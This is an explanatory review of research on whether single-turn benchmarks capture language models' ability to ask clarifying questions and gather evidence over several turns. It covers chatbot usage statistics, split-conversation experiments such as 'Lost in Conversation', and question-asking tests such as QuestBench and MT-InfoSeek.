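# Single-turn benchmarks and language models' ability to ask questions, run experiments and gather evidence over several turns

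## What single-turn benchmarks measure and how people use chatbots

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the same tasks to different language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and compare the scores. In the 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert describes laboratories that work to raise their models' scores on about fifty benchmarks, then publish the results for a subset of them.

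Many of the best-known benchmarks are single-turn, meaning that a model can solve each task from the first message and the grader looks at only one reply. Lambert sums up the early procedure as "Prompt in, completion out, grade it", where the prompt is the text the model receives and the completion is the text it produces.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a typical single-turn problem from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to find how long he will take to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and the answer is 5 hours. A grading program extracts the final number from the model's reply and compares it with the stored answer.

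This arrangement rests on the assumptions that the prompt settles the right answer and that one reply is enough to judge by. The prompt can settle the answer without containing every fact needed to find it. Lambert shows an item from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, about American GDP per head in 1850. The figure has to come from the model's training, but no further fact about the person asking would change which of the four options is right. Under the second assumption, a model that answered the snowball problem by asking whether Jay takes any breaks would score nothing, since the reply contains no number to extract. The assumption still applies when a model writes long reasoning before its answer, because the reasoning is part of the same reply.

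If the problem said that some snowballs melt but didn't give the melting rate, it would be underspecified, meaning that it lacked information needed to fix one right answer. Ambiguity is a different fault, in which the wording allows more than one reading. If Jay and his sister "made 20 snowballs each hour", the hourly total is 20 if they worked as a pair and 40 if each of them made 20. A model can address either fault by asking the user a clarifying question, which seeks missing information or settles which reading is meant. The two faults can overlap, but they probably call for different skills. A careful reader can find an ambiguity by examining the sentence closely, while finding a missing fact requires working out what the answer depends on.

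### Where the missing evidence is

A model may have to get missing evidence from the user, from documents and tools, or from an environment where it can try things out. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) quotes a request from a public collection of chats: "Suggest me places near 72nd St where I can park my car." Only the user can say which city this is and how long the car will stay. A model with a search tool can find prices and opening hours in documents without asking the user. In an environment, the evidence may not exist until someone acts, as when a programmer looking for a bug changes one line and runs the program to see what happens.

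A turn is either one message to the model and its reply, or one action in an environment and the observation it returns. Information-seeking means choosing and taking steps (questions, searches, experiments) that obtain evidence needed for an answer.

*Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) contains tasks that require a model to gather information over several turns. In one, a rule-based program plays a user with hidden tastes in films. The model asks it ten questions about one set of films and then recommends a film from another set. In a second task, the model has up to 18 turns to feed inputs to several unknown logic circuits and observe the outputs, and then writes out the full table of which inputs give which outputs. In a single-turn version of either task, the model could only guess, because it could not ask or test anything first.

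Asking more questions is not always better. Herlihy and colleagues count the user's effort as a drawback, and in their view no rational user would put up with a chatbot that asks unlimited questions before answering. Search researchers were studying clarifying questions before chatbots became popular. In 2019, Mohammad Aliannejadi and colleagues released Qulac, a collection of clarifying questions and answers for web searches that were ambiguous or had several aspects. In ClariQ, a shared challenge in 2020, systems had to decide whether a search needed a clarifying question and which one to ask.

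### Why a second turn is not enough

A test can have several turns and still involve no information-seeking. The classic example is MT-Bench, now mostly of historical interest. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote its 80 questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories, each with an opening message and a follow-up. In one mathematics item, the user defines the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), which is 0, then asks for an x for which f(x) = 0. A model that answered the first part correctly already has the answer to the follow-up, and the user provides all the information it needs for both.

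One writing item in MT-Bench opens with a request for a travel blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii, with cultural experiences and must-see attractions. A human ghostwriter would want to know what happened on the trip. A model that asked would get no answer, because Zheng and colleagues fixed the next message in advance as an instruction to rewrite the post so that every sentence starts with the letter A. The sensible response is therefore to make up the details of the trip.

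GPT-4 scores each turn from 1 to 10, and the final score is the average over turns, according to *GATEAU* (2024), a training-data selection paper that uses the benchmark. Laban and colleagues call such conversations "episodic", meaning that they break up into subtasks that a grader could mark in isolation. They classify most of the earlier multi-turn tests they reviewed as episodic.

MT-Bench is still a reasonable test for its original purpose. Zheng and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a strong model could replace human judges, and GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. A chain of tasks also measures whether a model keeps track of earlier text and follows a changed instruction, which people care about.

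Single-turn tests are no longer the only kind in use. Lambert describes a move towards tests of professional work, such as SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. In these tests the model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model takes actions and sees their results, so it gathers evidence from an environment. Test designers decide separately whether to include a person who can answer the model's questions.

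### What people do with chatbots

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are two large public collections of conversations that people had with various models through free websites run by researchers. Most of these conversations are short. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a mean of 1.61 turns per conversation for WildChat and 2.02 for LMSYS-Chat-1M, with a median of one in both. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single exchange makes up over 60% of the chats in WildChat and 67% in LMSYS-Chat-1M. These figures suggest that single-turn tests resemble ordinary use, but turn counts don't show whether a chat ended after one reply because the answer was good or because the person gave up. Visitors to a free research site may also behave differently from people with an account and a job to finish.

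Other samples contain longer conversations, for different reasons. Yan and colleagues collected 142,808 chats that users had published by link, and found a mean of 4.62 turns and a median of two. The mean ranged from 1.41 on Perplexity, a service built around web search, to 5.28 on ChatGPT. People publish the chats they think are worth showing, so private and dull ones are missing. Jin and colleagues recruited 1,058 participants, who chose their own tasks and wrote down their thoughts while they worked. The median conversation had eight messages, or four exchanges. Participants had ten minutes for each task and knew that researchers would read the result, which may well have made the conversations longer.

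Jin and colleagues classed 57% of user messages as extending or building on the previous task, and only 2.9% as another attempt at it. This is some evidence that users don't spend most of their later messages repairing bad first answers. The evidence is limited, though, because "extending" covers people who supply a detail missing from their opening message as well as people who simply want more.

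The figures also depend heavily on how researchers count. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) report a mean of 3.3 for WildChat, about double Yan and colleagues' figure. They included only American users writing in English and counted only answers that the user replied to, which excluded every one-exchange chat. Among the replies in WildChat and ShareChat that responded to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% questioned or disputed it, according to labels assigned by a language model.

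Conversation length also varies across commercial products. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) covers 4,000 conversations with a customer-service agent in live use. The median conversation had three user turns, and 24.3% had just one. In the *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in the chat and Cowork products. In Claude Code, where the model works more independently, the median session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt. Such a session is not single-turn in the sense defined above if the model opened files and ran commands along the way, but the person had only one chance to say what they wanted unless the model asked a question.

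The shift towards handing whole tasks to chatbots has not been steady. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that the share of Claude.ai conversations in which the user gives a task and Claude completes it without follow-up questions fell from 39% to 32% between Anthropic's figures for August 2025 and its next report.

Herlihy and colleagues took 600 queries at random from OpenAssistant, an open collection of conversations with chatbots, and had a language model sort them into three classes. The model classed more than 23% as critically underspecified, meaning that one or more important factors were missing and a good answer was difficult without them. Besides the parking request, their examples include one from a person who doesn't know why a friend barely talks to them any more.

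With 600 queries, chance alone could move the share by about three percentage points either way. More seriously, the sample holds only English queries of at least three words, and Herlihy and colleagues checked their classifier's accuracy on artificial queries. Their formal definition is also broad, since it counts a query as underspecified whenever the user's goal is uncertain, even if the cause is ambiguous wording. On the other hand, they note that many OpenAssistant users had experience writing prompts, and they suspect that novices leave out more. Roughly a quarter is a reasonable starting point for chats of that kind in 2023, but it is weak evidence about office software or coding agents in late 2026.

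The largest studies of chatbot use come from OpenAI and concern subject matter. *How people are using ChatGPT* (2025), based on 1.5 million conversations, classed 49% of messages as asking (for information or advice), 40% as doing (requesting that the model produce something) and 11% as expressing. The working paper behind it, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing account for nearly 80% of conversations. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) found that doing was more than twice as common at work as outside it, where asking was still the largest category. These studies cover only individual accounts. The latest release, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026 and excludes company accounts and the coding tool Codex, so it probably understates business and technical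 use.

These categories do not record whether a request included all the information needed to answer it. OpenAI's instructions to its classifier list both who was president after Lincoln and what to look for when choosing a health plan as examples of asking, although a good answer about health plans depends on the person's age, income and medical history. The labels also apply only to what users write, so they do not show how often ChatGPT asked a question in return. Since practical guidance is a prominent category, many requests plausibly depend on facts about the person, but the tables do not show how many.

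The central claim, that a high score on single-turn benchmarks is poor evidence of skill at information-seeking, is therefore a hypothesis that the usage figures do not establish. A model may solve nearly every fully stated problem and still fail to notice what is missing, choose a useless question or experiment, or give a premature answer, meaning a final answer before the information obtained determines it. There is some reason to take the hypothesis seriously, because Laban and colleagues measured lower scores when the same tasks arrived in pieces, and Herlihy and colleagues conjecture that training on single replies favours answering at once. The hypothesis would be weakened if scores on interactive tasks rose and fell with single-turn scores, or if newer models closed the gap without special effort to teach them to ask questions. It would also matter much less in practice if a sensible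 guess served people just as well for most requests that lack information.

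## What happens when the same task is given piece by piece

Laban and colleagues took problems from single-turn benchmarks, cut each one into pieces, and compared models' scores on the whole problem with their scores when the pieces arrived one at a time. Because the task and the grading rule stay the same, this comparison is more direct than one between two different benchmarks. The paper won a Best Paper Award at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, according to the web page for the paper's code, Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*.

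### How the experiment works

The snowball problem is split into five pieces. The first piece always states the general aim, here "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Each of the others adds one detail: he is preparing for a fight with his sister, he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes. GPT-4o did the first round of splitting and rewording. Laban and colleagues then joined the pieces back together, both in order and shuffled, and dropped any problem where either joined version scored below 80% of the original's score. Two of the researchers checked every remaining problem.

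A language model simulates the user and has all the pieces of the task. At each turn it reveals at most one piece, choosing the one that best fits the conversation and rewording it. Nobody tells the model being tested that the first request is incomplete. A separate program sorts each of the tested model's replies into one of seven kinds, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an answer attempt, and only answer attempts are graded. On tasks with a right answer, the conversation ends when an attempt is correct or the pieces run out. A wrong early guess therefore has no direct penalty, because the model can try again at the next turn.

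Laban and colleagues used five conditions. The scores below are averages over the four tasks with right or wrong answers.

| Condition | What the model receives | What it helps to check | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The original problem in one message | Ability on the complete task | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| Concatenated | All the pieces in one message, as a list | Whether cutting and rewording lost information | 90.9 | 84.4 |
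| Split ("sharded" in the paper) | One piece per turn | The effect of late information | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Recap | A split conversation, then a last message repeating everything the user said | Whether the model recovers once everything is in one place | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| Snowball | At each turn, the new piece and all the earlier ones | Whether constant reminders prevent the fall | 65.3 | 61.8 |

(The snowball condition takes its name from the growing message and has nothing to do with Jay.)

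Across all 15 models in the main experiment, scores in the concatenated condition averaged 95.1% of those with the full problem, so the pieces aren't simply a worse description of the task. The last message in the recap condition contains everything in the concatenated list, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with recap than with the list alone. The main difference is the conversation before that message, including the model's own earlier answers. Recap isn't a practical remedy, since nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. Snowball is practical, but for GPT-4o it closed less than a fifth of the gap between split and full.

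### How large the fall is

The main experiment used the first three conditions, with 600 problems and ten runs of each, for more than 200,000 conversations in total. The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school mathematics problems, writing captions for tables, and summarising about twenty documents with citations. Every model did worse on every task when the problem was split. The scores of o3 and DeepSeek-R1, the two models that write out long reasoning before they answer, dropped about as much as those of the other models.

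Laban and colleagues report the drop in two ways. In their introduction, they give average scores of 90% for whole problems and 65% for split ones, a loss of 25 points. In their abstract, they give an average relative drop of 39%. To calculate it, they express each model's split score on each task as a percentage of its full score, then average over the six tasks. By this measure, the 15 models kept between 50.5% and 66.1% of their original scores, with a mean of 61%, which is an average loss of 39%.

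This method gives a lot of weight to tasks with low scores. GPT-4o's 26-point loss on mathematics was 28% of its score, while its 13-point loss on summaries was 56%. The 90 and 65 are best read as round numbers for strong models on the easier tasks, because in the detailed results no model averages even 80 across all six tasks when given the full problem.

An average can fall because a model can no longer solve some problems at all, or because it solves them only some of the time. To separate these, Laban and colleagues take the scores S₁ to S_N from N runs of the same problem, each between 0 and 100, and define three quantities:

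- average performance: P = (S₁ + … + S_N) / N
- aptitude: A = the 90th percentile of the scores
- unreliability: U = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

They compute these for each problem and then average over problems. Suppose a model always solves nine problems out of ten and never solves the tenth. Its average and aptitude are both 90, and its unreliability is 0. Now suppose that splitting the problems lowers the average to 60. If the model always solves six problems and never the other four, aptitude drops to 60 and unreliability stays at 0. If it instead solves each of nine problems in six or seven runs out of ten, aptitude stays at 90 and unreliability rises to 90.

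The results were closer to the second case. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled, and good and bad runs of the same problem differed by about 50 points. Lowering the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, helped only with whole problems. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 on whole problems and still about 30 on split ones.

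Aptitude is a lenient measure. On a task with right or wrong answers, a model that succeeds in three runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100. The small loss of aptitude means that a good run is usually still possible, but a person who has only one conversation may get a bad run.

Two smaller experiments help show what causes the fall. In one, Laban and colleagues split 31 problems into two to eight pieces, and both models they tried became much less reliable with just two pieces. In the other, they gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a German document to translate, two sentences at a time, and found no real loss. Each pair of sentences can be translated separately, so later sentences don't overturn earlier work. The problem evidently arises when a new piece changes the answer as a whole, not simply from having several turns.

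### Where an early answer does harm

If the model receives the facts about Jay in the order above, it knows after four pieces that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. The obvious answer is then 60 / 20 = 3 hours, and nothing in the conversation indicates that a fact is missing. The fifth piece, that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes, changes the answer to 5 hours.

Answering "3 hours" at the fourth turn does no harm if the model then restarts the calculation, but it can lead to an error if the model adjusts the old answer instead. The model might calculate that 24 snowballs melt in those 3 hours and add 1.2 hours to replace them, for a total of 4.2 hours. This is wrong because the snowballs keep melting during the extra time.

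Answering at the first turn is riskier because the model has to make things up. In one conversation from Laban and colleagues, the user wants a total calorie count, but Llama 3.1 8B first describes four irrelevant pastries. It then keeps updating these invented details along with the user's facts, and finally gives the calories for one kind of muffin instead of the total.

On the Python and mathematics tasks, models scored an average of 30.9 when they made their first attempt in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Nearly every model showed this pattern, but it is only a correlation, and some problems may be both harder and more likely to prompt an early answer. Answers also tended to be longer in split conversations. Even correct Python programs were 27% longer on average than those written in response to a single message, which suggests that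 parts of earlier attempts remained in the final program.

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the model's earlier replies more directly. They replayed 2,973 finished split conversations, keeping the user's messages but replacing each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final answer again. On the tasks with right or wrong answers, this turned 50.9% of the failures into successes and 14.7% of the successes into failures. Successes were initially more common, so the net gain was modest, and the average score over all six tasks rose by 2.7 points.

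The effect of replacing a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" depended heavily on the task. Scores for calling software tools rose by 22 points, while scores for writing code fell by 13, probably because an earlier draft of a program is often worth keeping. Padding "Acknowledged" to the length of the original replies made almost no difference, so the benefit doesn't come merely from a shorter conversation. Some of the answers that became correct might also have been correct on a rerun with no edits. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their most effective edits to single replies, 17 did not give the same kind of result every time. A model's own earlier text causes some of the failures, but deleting all of it is a poor remedy.

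### Is the simulated user to blame?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, object that the simulated user is unhelpful. When the model makes a wrong assumption, the simulated user adds the next fact without correcting the mistake, and the model takes this as agreement. Liu and colleagues also consider it rational for a model to answer early by guessing what a typical user means, because training rewards helpfulness and people often prefer a provisional answer to a string of questions.

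Their argument splits the task into two parts. If C is the conversation so far, I a possible intention of the user and R a reply, then

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C),

where the sum runs over the possible intentions. The first factor is the model's ability to carry out a known request, and the second is its ability to work out what the request is. Liu and colleagues hold that only the second suffers in a split conversation. They add that bigger models or better training cannot repair it alone, because the facts needed to identify the intention are missing from C.

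To test this, they put a second model, the "mediator", between the user and the model that does the task. The mediator rewrites the conversation as one complete request, following a short list of rules that another model derived by comparing failed conversations with the successful single-message versions. On the four tasks with right or wrong answers, GPT-5.2 rose from 48.5 in split conversations to 72.6 with the mediator, which closed a little over half of the gap to its score of 92.7 on the full problem. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 closed about three-fifths of theirs. Liu and colleagues had also put the pieces in a natural order, so jumbled facts do not explain the lower scores in their split condition.

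These results show that much of the lost performance can be recovered, but they support the explanation less well. Facts are missing partway through a split conversation, but by the last turn the simulated user has stated everything in the original problem. The concatenated condition shows that models can use those same pieces when they arrive together. The mediator's only source of facts about the particular problem is the conversation, so if it can reconstruct the request, the conversation contains enough information to do so.

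The rules also suggest that the model's earlier guesses are a problem. Under one rule that Liu and colleagues print, the mediator collects the details the user gave and ignores the AI's replies. This removes the model's own assumptions, so the model that does the task never sees them again, and it has little to do with a particular user's habits. A plain summary of the conversation, without such rules, raised GPT-4o-mini's average by only about one point.

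More importantly, Liu and colleagues did not test a simulated user who corrects mistakes, as their objection requires. Such a user would probably help a good deal when the wrong assumption is visible, as with the invented pastries. It would help less with a database query, because the person asking often can't read the code well enough to see what the model assumed. The objection is a good reason not to take 39% as an estimate of what ordinary people experience, but it doesn't explain why models often fail after they have received everything they need. A later section discusses wider doubts about simulated users.

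### Users who change their minds, and newer models

In all of these experiments the user knows what they want from the start and never takes anything back. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tests late details too, but adds revisions and switches of task. A user who asks for a restaurant in New York might later mention that they are vegan (a late detail), change New York to Brooklyn (a revision), or move on to booking a table (a switch of task). Tack and colleagues built each conversation backwards from a benchmark problem, so the last message always completes the original request and the original grader can mark the final answer.

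With two changes of each kind, GPT-5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics, from 80% to 71% on database queries, from 65% to 57% on difficult web-style searches, and from 86% to 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The other eight models also fell on nearly every test. Three of them dropped to zero on SWE-bench Verified, but at least some of those zeros reflect the limit of 100 tool calls per turn, which GPT-5.1, for example, used up. DeepSeek V3.2, which had a limit of 200, did not drop on the same test.

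The breakdown by kind of change is the most useful part of the paper for judging how far models have come since 2025:

| GPT-5.5, accuracy in % | Mathematics | Database queries | Search | Software bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem in one message | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two late details | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two switches of task | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |

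GPT-5.5 scored only 3 points lower on mathematics when details arrived late and nothing else changed, the condition closest to the original experiment. GPT-4o had lost 26 points on problems from the same collection, although those problems were split into smaller pieces. On search, GPT-5.5 lost 19 points, which is hard to attribute to chance even with only 100 questions. The cause is unclear, since GPT-5.5 did better on search (57%) when the conversation also included revisions and switches.

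Tack and colleagues found that the length of the conversation did not explain the lower scores. Adding three turns that repeated earlier messages left GPT-5.1's accuracy on mathematics at about 87%, while adding three more changes to the request lowered it to 82%. When the task switched twice, restating exactly what the user currently wanted in every message raised GPT-5.5's score on database queries from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it scored with a single message. Training alone also seems to narrow the gap. Fewer than 50 steps of reinforcement learning on such conversations raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 64% to 76% on mathematics with changing requests, without lowering its accuracy on single messages.

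Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, found that a model can also make mistakes when a user mentions a change and then rejects it, even though the request ends up exactly as it began.

Reruns of the original experiment also found that the gap has shrunk but not closed. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the six tasks with newer models and found an average drop of 33%, down from 39%. On Python, some models lost only 10 to 20%. In Li and colleagues' September 2026 rerun, the loss ranged from 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for Qwen3-14B, with GPT-4o at 19.3. Grok 4.5 scored highest when given the whole problem at once but did not have the smallest loss. Five models are thin evidence, but this fits the hypothesis that single-turn scores are a poor guide to performance over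 several turns.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering. Most became less accurate when a question arrived as a series of clues, but at least one kept almost all of its single-turn performance. For some retrieval methods, merging the conversation into one question eliminated the loss.

### Information that arrives unasked

All of these experiments are seriously limited as tests of whether models can seek information, because the user supplies the missing facts whether or not the model asks for them. In Laban and colleagues' design, a good question may bring a fact forward by a turn or two, but a model that asks nothing gets the same facts by the end. The average score even went up slightly in the "Acknowledged" replay, where the model's side of the conversation contained no questions before the final answer.

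Split conversations therefore test whether a model can cope with late information, which is a useful skill. They can't show whether it would have noticed that the melting rate was missing, asked about it, or stopped asking at the right moment. They also don't measure final sufficiency, meaning whether the information the model obtained determines the answer, because the design guarantees it. A model could score perfectly on these tests and still do badly with a user who only answers questions. A model that handles late information poorly could do well with that user if it asked for everything before attempting an answer, since it would avoid most of the trouble with early guesses.

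Extra turns can also raise a score. *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks* (Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested five models on 55 programming tasks, each with a list of requirements that build on one another. Each model first wrote a solution unaided. A second model, which could see a reference solution, then gave short hints about what had failed, and the first model tried again. The score is the average percentage of requirements met, counting a requirement only if the ones it depends on are also met.

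| Model | Without hints | With hints from GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 50.6 | 58.9 |
| o3-mini | 55.8 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.8 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.0 | 45.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.5 | 6.6 |

Rontogiannis and colleagues conclude too broadly that single-turn benchmarks "severely underestimate" what models can do. The results for o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini give the claim some support, because some of their apparent inability disappeared after a hint. But of the five models, one barely changed and two got worse. GPT-3.5 often failed to write a complete program again after receiving feedback. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave the hints, most models gained very little.

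The content of the hints also matters. One of the printed examples names the exact dataset that the program has to load and the function for loading it, and the gains were most consistent on requirements involving datasets and the programming environment. In those cases, the first attempt probably failed because the model lacked a fact that a programmer would have looked up in a minute. The model received that fact without asking for it, so the gains show what it can do once it has the fact, but not whether it would have looked for it. Even so, the hints changed the ranking, moving o4-mini from third of the five models to first.

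## Recognising what information is missing

To test whether a model notices a missing fact, a tester has to know which facts are missing. This is difficult with everyday requests. For example, someone who asks for a place to park near 72nd Street may or may not care about the price, and two sensible people would probably ask different clarifying questions. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks so regular that a program can work out exactly what each answer depends on.

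### Tasks as variables and constraints

In their simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. Let x₀ be the number she started with, x₁ the number she ate and y the number left. The story gives one equation, y = x₀ − x₁, and one known value, x₁ = 1. That isn't enough to work out y, but also knowing x₀ would be.

Computer scientists call a task of this kind a constraint satisfaction problem. It consists of variables, the values each variable may take, constraints that connect the variables, the values already known, and a target variable whose value the user wants. The task has a single answer if the target takes the same value in every solution that fits the constraints and the known values, and it is underspecified if the target's value varies between solutions. Ambiguity arises one step earlier, when a reader translates the request into constraints.

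A set of unknown variables is sufficient if learning their values would determine the target, whatever those values turned out to be. More formally, write Ω for the list of possible assignments and Y(ω) for the value of the target in assignment ω. A set S is sufficient if, for any two assignments ω₁ and ω₂ in Ω,

if ω₁ and ω₂ agree on every variable in S, then Y(ω₁) = Y(ω₂).

A minimal sufficient set is a smallest set with this property, and k is the number of variables in it. Janet's missing x₀ forms such a set by itself, so k = 1.

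In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the account from one missing fact to several. They illustrate it with a guessing game about four animals that can swim, in which the player may ask about gills, eggs and feathers.

| Animal | Gills | Lays eggs | Feathers | Facts needed to identify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | yes | yes | no | 1 (it has gills) |
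| Dolphin | no | no | no | 1 (it lays no eggs) |
| Penguin | no | yes | yes | 1 (it has feathers) |
| Turtle | no | yes | no | 3 |

(Many real sharks bear live young, but the game only needs a fixed answer for each animal.)

No two of these facts are always enough to identify the animal. An animal that lays eggs and has no gills could be a penguin or a turtle. One with neither gills nor feathers could be a dolphin or a turtle, and one that lays eggs and has no feathers could be a shark or a turtle. All three facts together distinguish the four animals, so k = 3. One question can still be enough, because only the shark has gills. Only the turtle requires all three facts. Huang and colleagues mistakenly write that the penguin does, but feathers alone identify it.

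The value of k depends on which questions the rules allow. If the player could ask whether the animal is warm-blooded and whether it has legs, the two answers would separate all four animals, and k would be 2.

k is also the length of a list of questions fixed in advance, which can include more questions than a conversation would need. Suppose a museum's ticket price depends on the visitor's age on weekdays and on their home town at weekends. The list has to include the day, the age and the town, so k = 3, but someone who asks about the day first never needs more than two questions. k is therefore an upper limit on the number of queries needed in the worst case, although Huang and colleagues describe it as that number itself.

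### One missing fact

Every underspecified task in QuestBench is missing exactly one fact. The model is given the task and a list of possible questions, and must pick one whose answer would make the task solvable. In a problem about Janet's eggs, for example, it can ask how many she had, ask how many she ate, or say that no question is needed. The model gets no answer to the question it picks, so QuestBench tests question-asking in a single turn.

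The tasks cover logic, planning and school mathematics. The logic tasks give rules about an imaginary person called Alice. Suppose that everyone smart is jittery, everyone both jittery and worried is pleasant, and everyone pleasant is worried. Alice is smart, and the model has to find out whether she is pleasant. It can do so by asking whether she is worried, since either answer determines whether she is pleasant. Asking whether she is jittery would waste a question, since that follows from her being smart. In the planning tasks, the model knows only part of the starting position of some blocks and has to find the shortest way to rearrange them. The mathematics problems come both in words and as equations.

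| Right question chosen, in % | Logic | Planning | Mathematics in equations | Mathematics in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9 | 42.3 | 98.0 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4 | 47.3 | 96.7 | 84.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1 | 7.5 | 94.7 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 24.5 | 96.7 | 86.8 |
| Search program, up to ten steps | 99.8 | 93.9 | 100 | 100 |

These models are old, so their scores now matter less than the comparison between choosing a question and solving the completed problem. Li, Kim and Wang restored the missing fact in each task, tested whether each model could solve it, and then looked only at the tasks that the model solved. On planning, this restriction raised GPT-4o's score for choosing the right question from 24.5% to 33.4%, and Gemini's from 47.3% to 53.8%. On logic, the scores barely changed. Li, Kim and Wang conclude that reasoning ability may be necessary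 for asking the right question but is not enough.

The logic results are weaker evidence than they seem. The completed logic tasks have yes-or-no answers, and when a task had several completed versions, a model only had to get one right. Gemma 2 2B, a very small model that almost never chose the right question, passed this filter on 1,101 of the 1,150 logic tasks, so the filter could hardly change the average. The planning results are more convincing because a model is unlikely to produce a working plan by luck.

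Li, Kim and Wang also mixed complete and incomplete tasks and let the models reply "not sure" when something was missing. About 42% of the planning tasks were incomplete, but GPT-4o gave that reply in 0.7% of cases, Gemini in 1.4% and Claude in 4.6%. Noticing that something was missing was only weakly correlated with identifying what it was, at 0.09 for logic and 0.11 for planning, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. Solving a problem was more strongly correlated with choosing the right question, at 0.24 for logic and 0.40 for planning.

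### Several missing facts

Huang and colleagues released their own test, MT-InfoSeek, in August 2026. Its 5,251 problems cover logic, school arithmetic, gene regulation, medical diagnosis and the game of Twenty Questions. A problem can have several versions with the same opening information but different hidden answers, for 9,006 task instances in all. Because the answers differ, a model can't score well by always naming the most likely one.

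An oracle, the part of the test that holds the hidden facts, answers the model's questions. In the logic and gene tasks, it gives the least helpful reply that is consistent with the hidden answer, so the scores for these tasks show how models perform with an unhelpful source. When Huang and colleagues reran the gene tasks with random and cooperative oracles, four models still did much worse when four facts were missing than when one was.

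Before any conversation, the models had to say how many facts a logic problem lacked. They called only 0.6% of the problems complete, but they were poor at judging how many facts were missing. GPT-5 gave the right number in 93.5% of problems with one missing fact, 50% with two and 25.5% with three. When two facts were missing, models guessed too low more than four times as often as too high, even though the options included two numbers below the right one and two above it.

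The 0.6% figure is weaker evidence that models notice gaps. All 600 logic problems were incomplete, so a model that always answered that something was missing would have been right every time. In the conversations about logic and genes, the instructions even stated that the initial facts were insufficient. Without that statement, the share of logic conversations in which Qwen3-4B obtained enough information fell by 14 percentage points, while the share for GPT-5-mini barely changed.

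The arithmetic tasks are a better test of whether a model notices missing information, because their instructions let the model decide whether it has enough. On the harder arithmetic problems with one missing number, Qwen3-30B asked an average of 0.46 questions per problem, so it asked nothing in more than half of them. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and gpt-oss-120B obtained the missing number every time. Stronger models seem to notice missing information in arithmetic without a hint, but weaker ones may not.

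#### Naming the missing facts

In a separate test, each model had to name all the missing facts in a logic problem at once, choosing up to four. No model named exactly the right set in more than 40% of problems with two missing facts, or 20% of those with three. Random guessing would do far worse, because the logic problems in QuestBench have 38 attributes on average, and 38 attributes form 703 pairs and 8,436 triples.

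Telling the models how many facts were missing made little difference when there were two or more. GPT-5-mini went from 11.0% to 14.5% with two missing facts, and GPT-5 went from 17.5% to 16.5% with three. The hint helped GPT-5 much more when one fact was missing, raising its score from 31.0% to 58.5%. Without the hint, GPT-5 had included the needed fact in 64.5% of those problems, but it often added others. Exact-set accuracy counts those answers as failures, although a real user would only have to answer an extra question or two.

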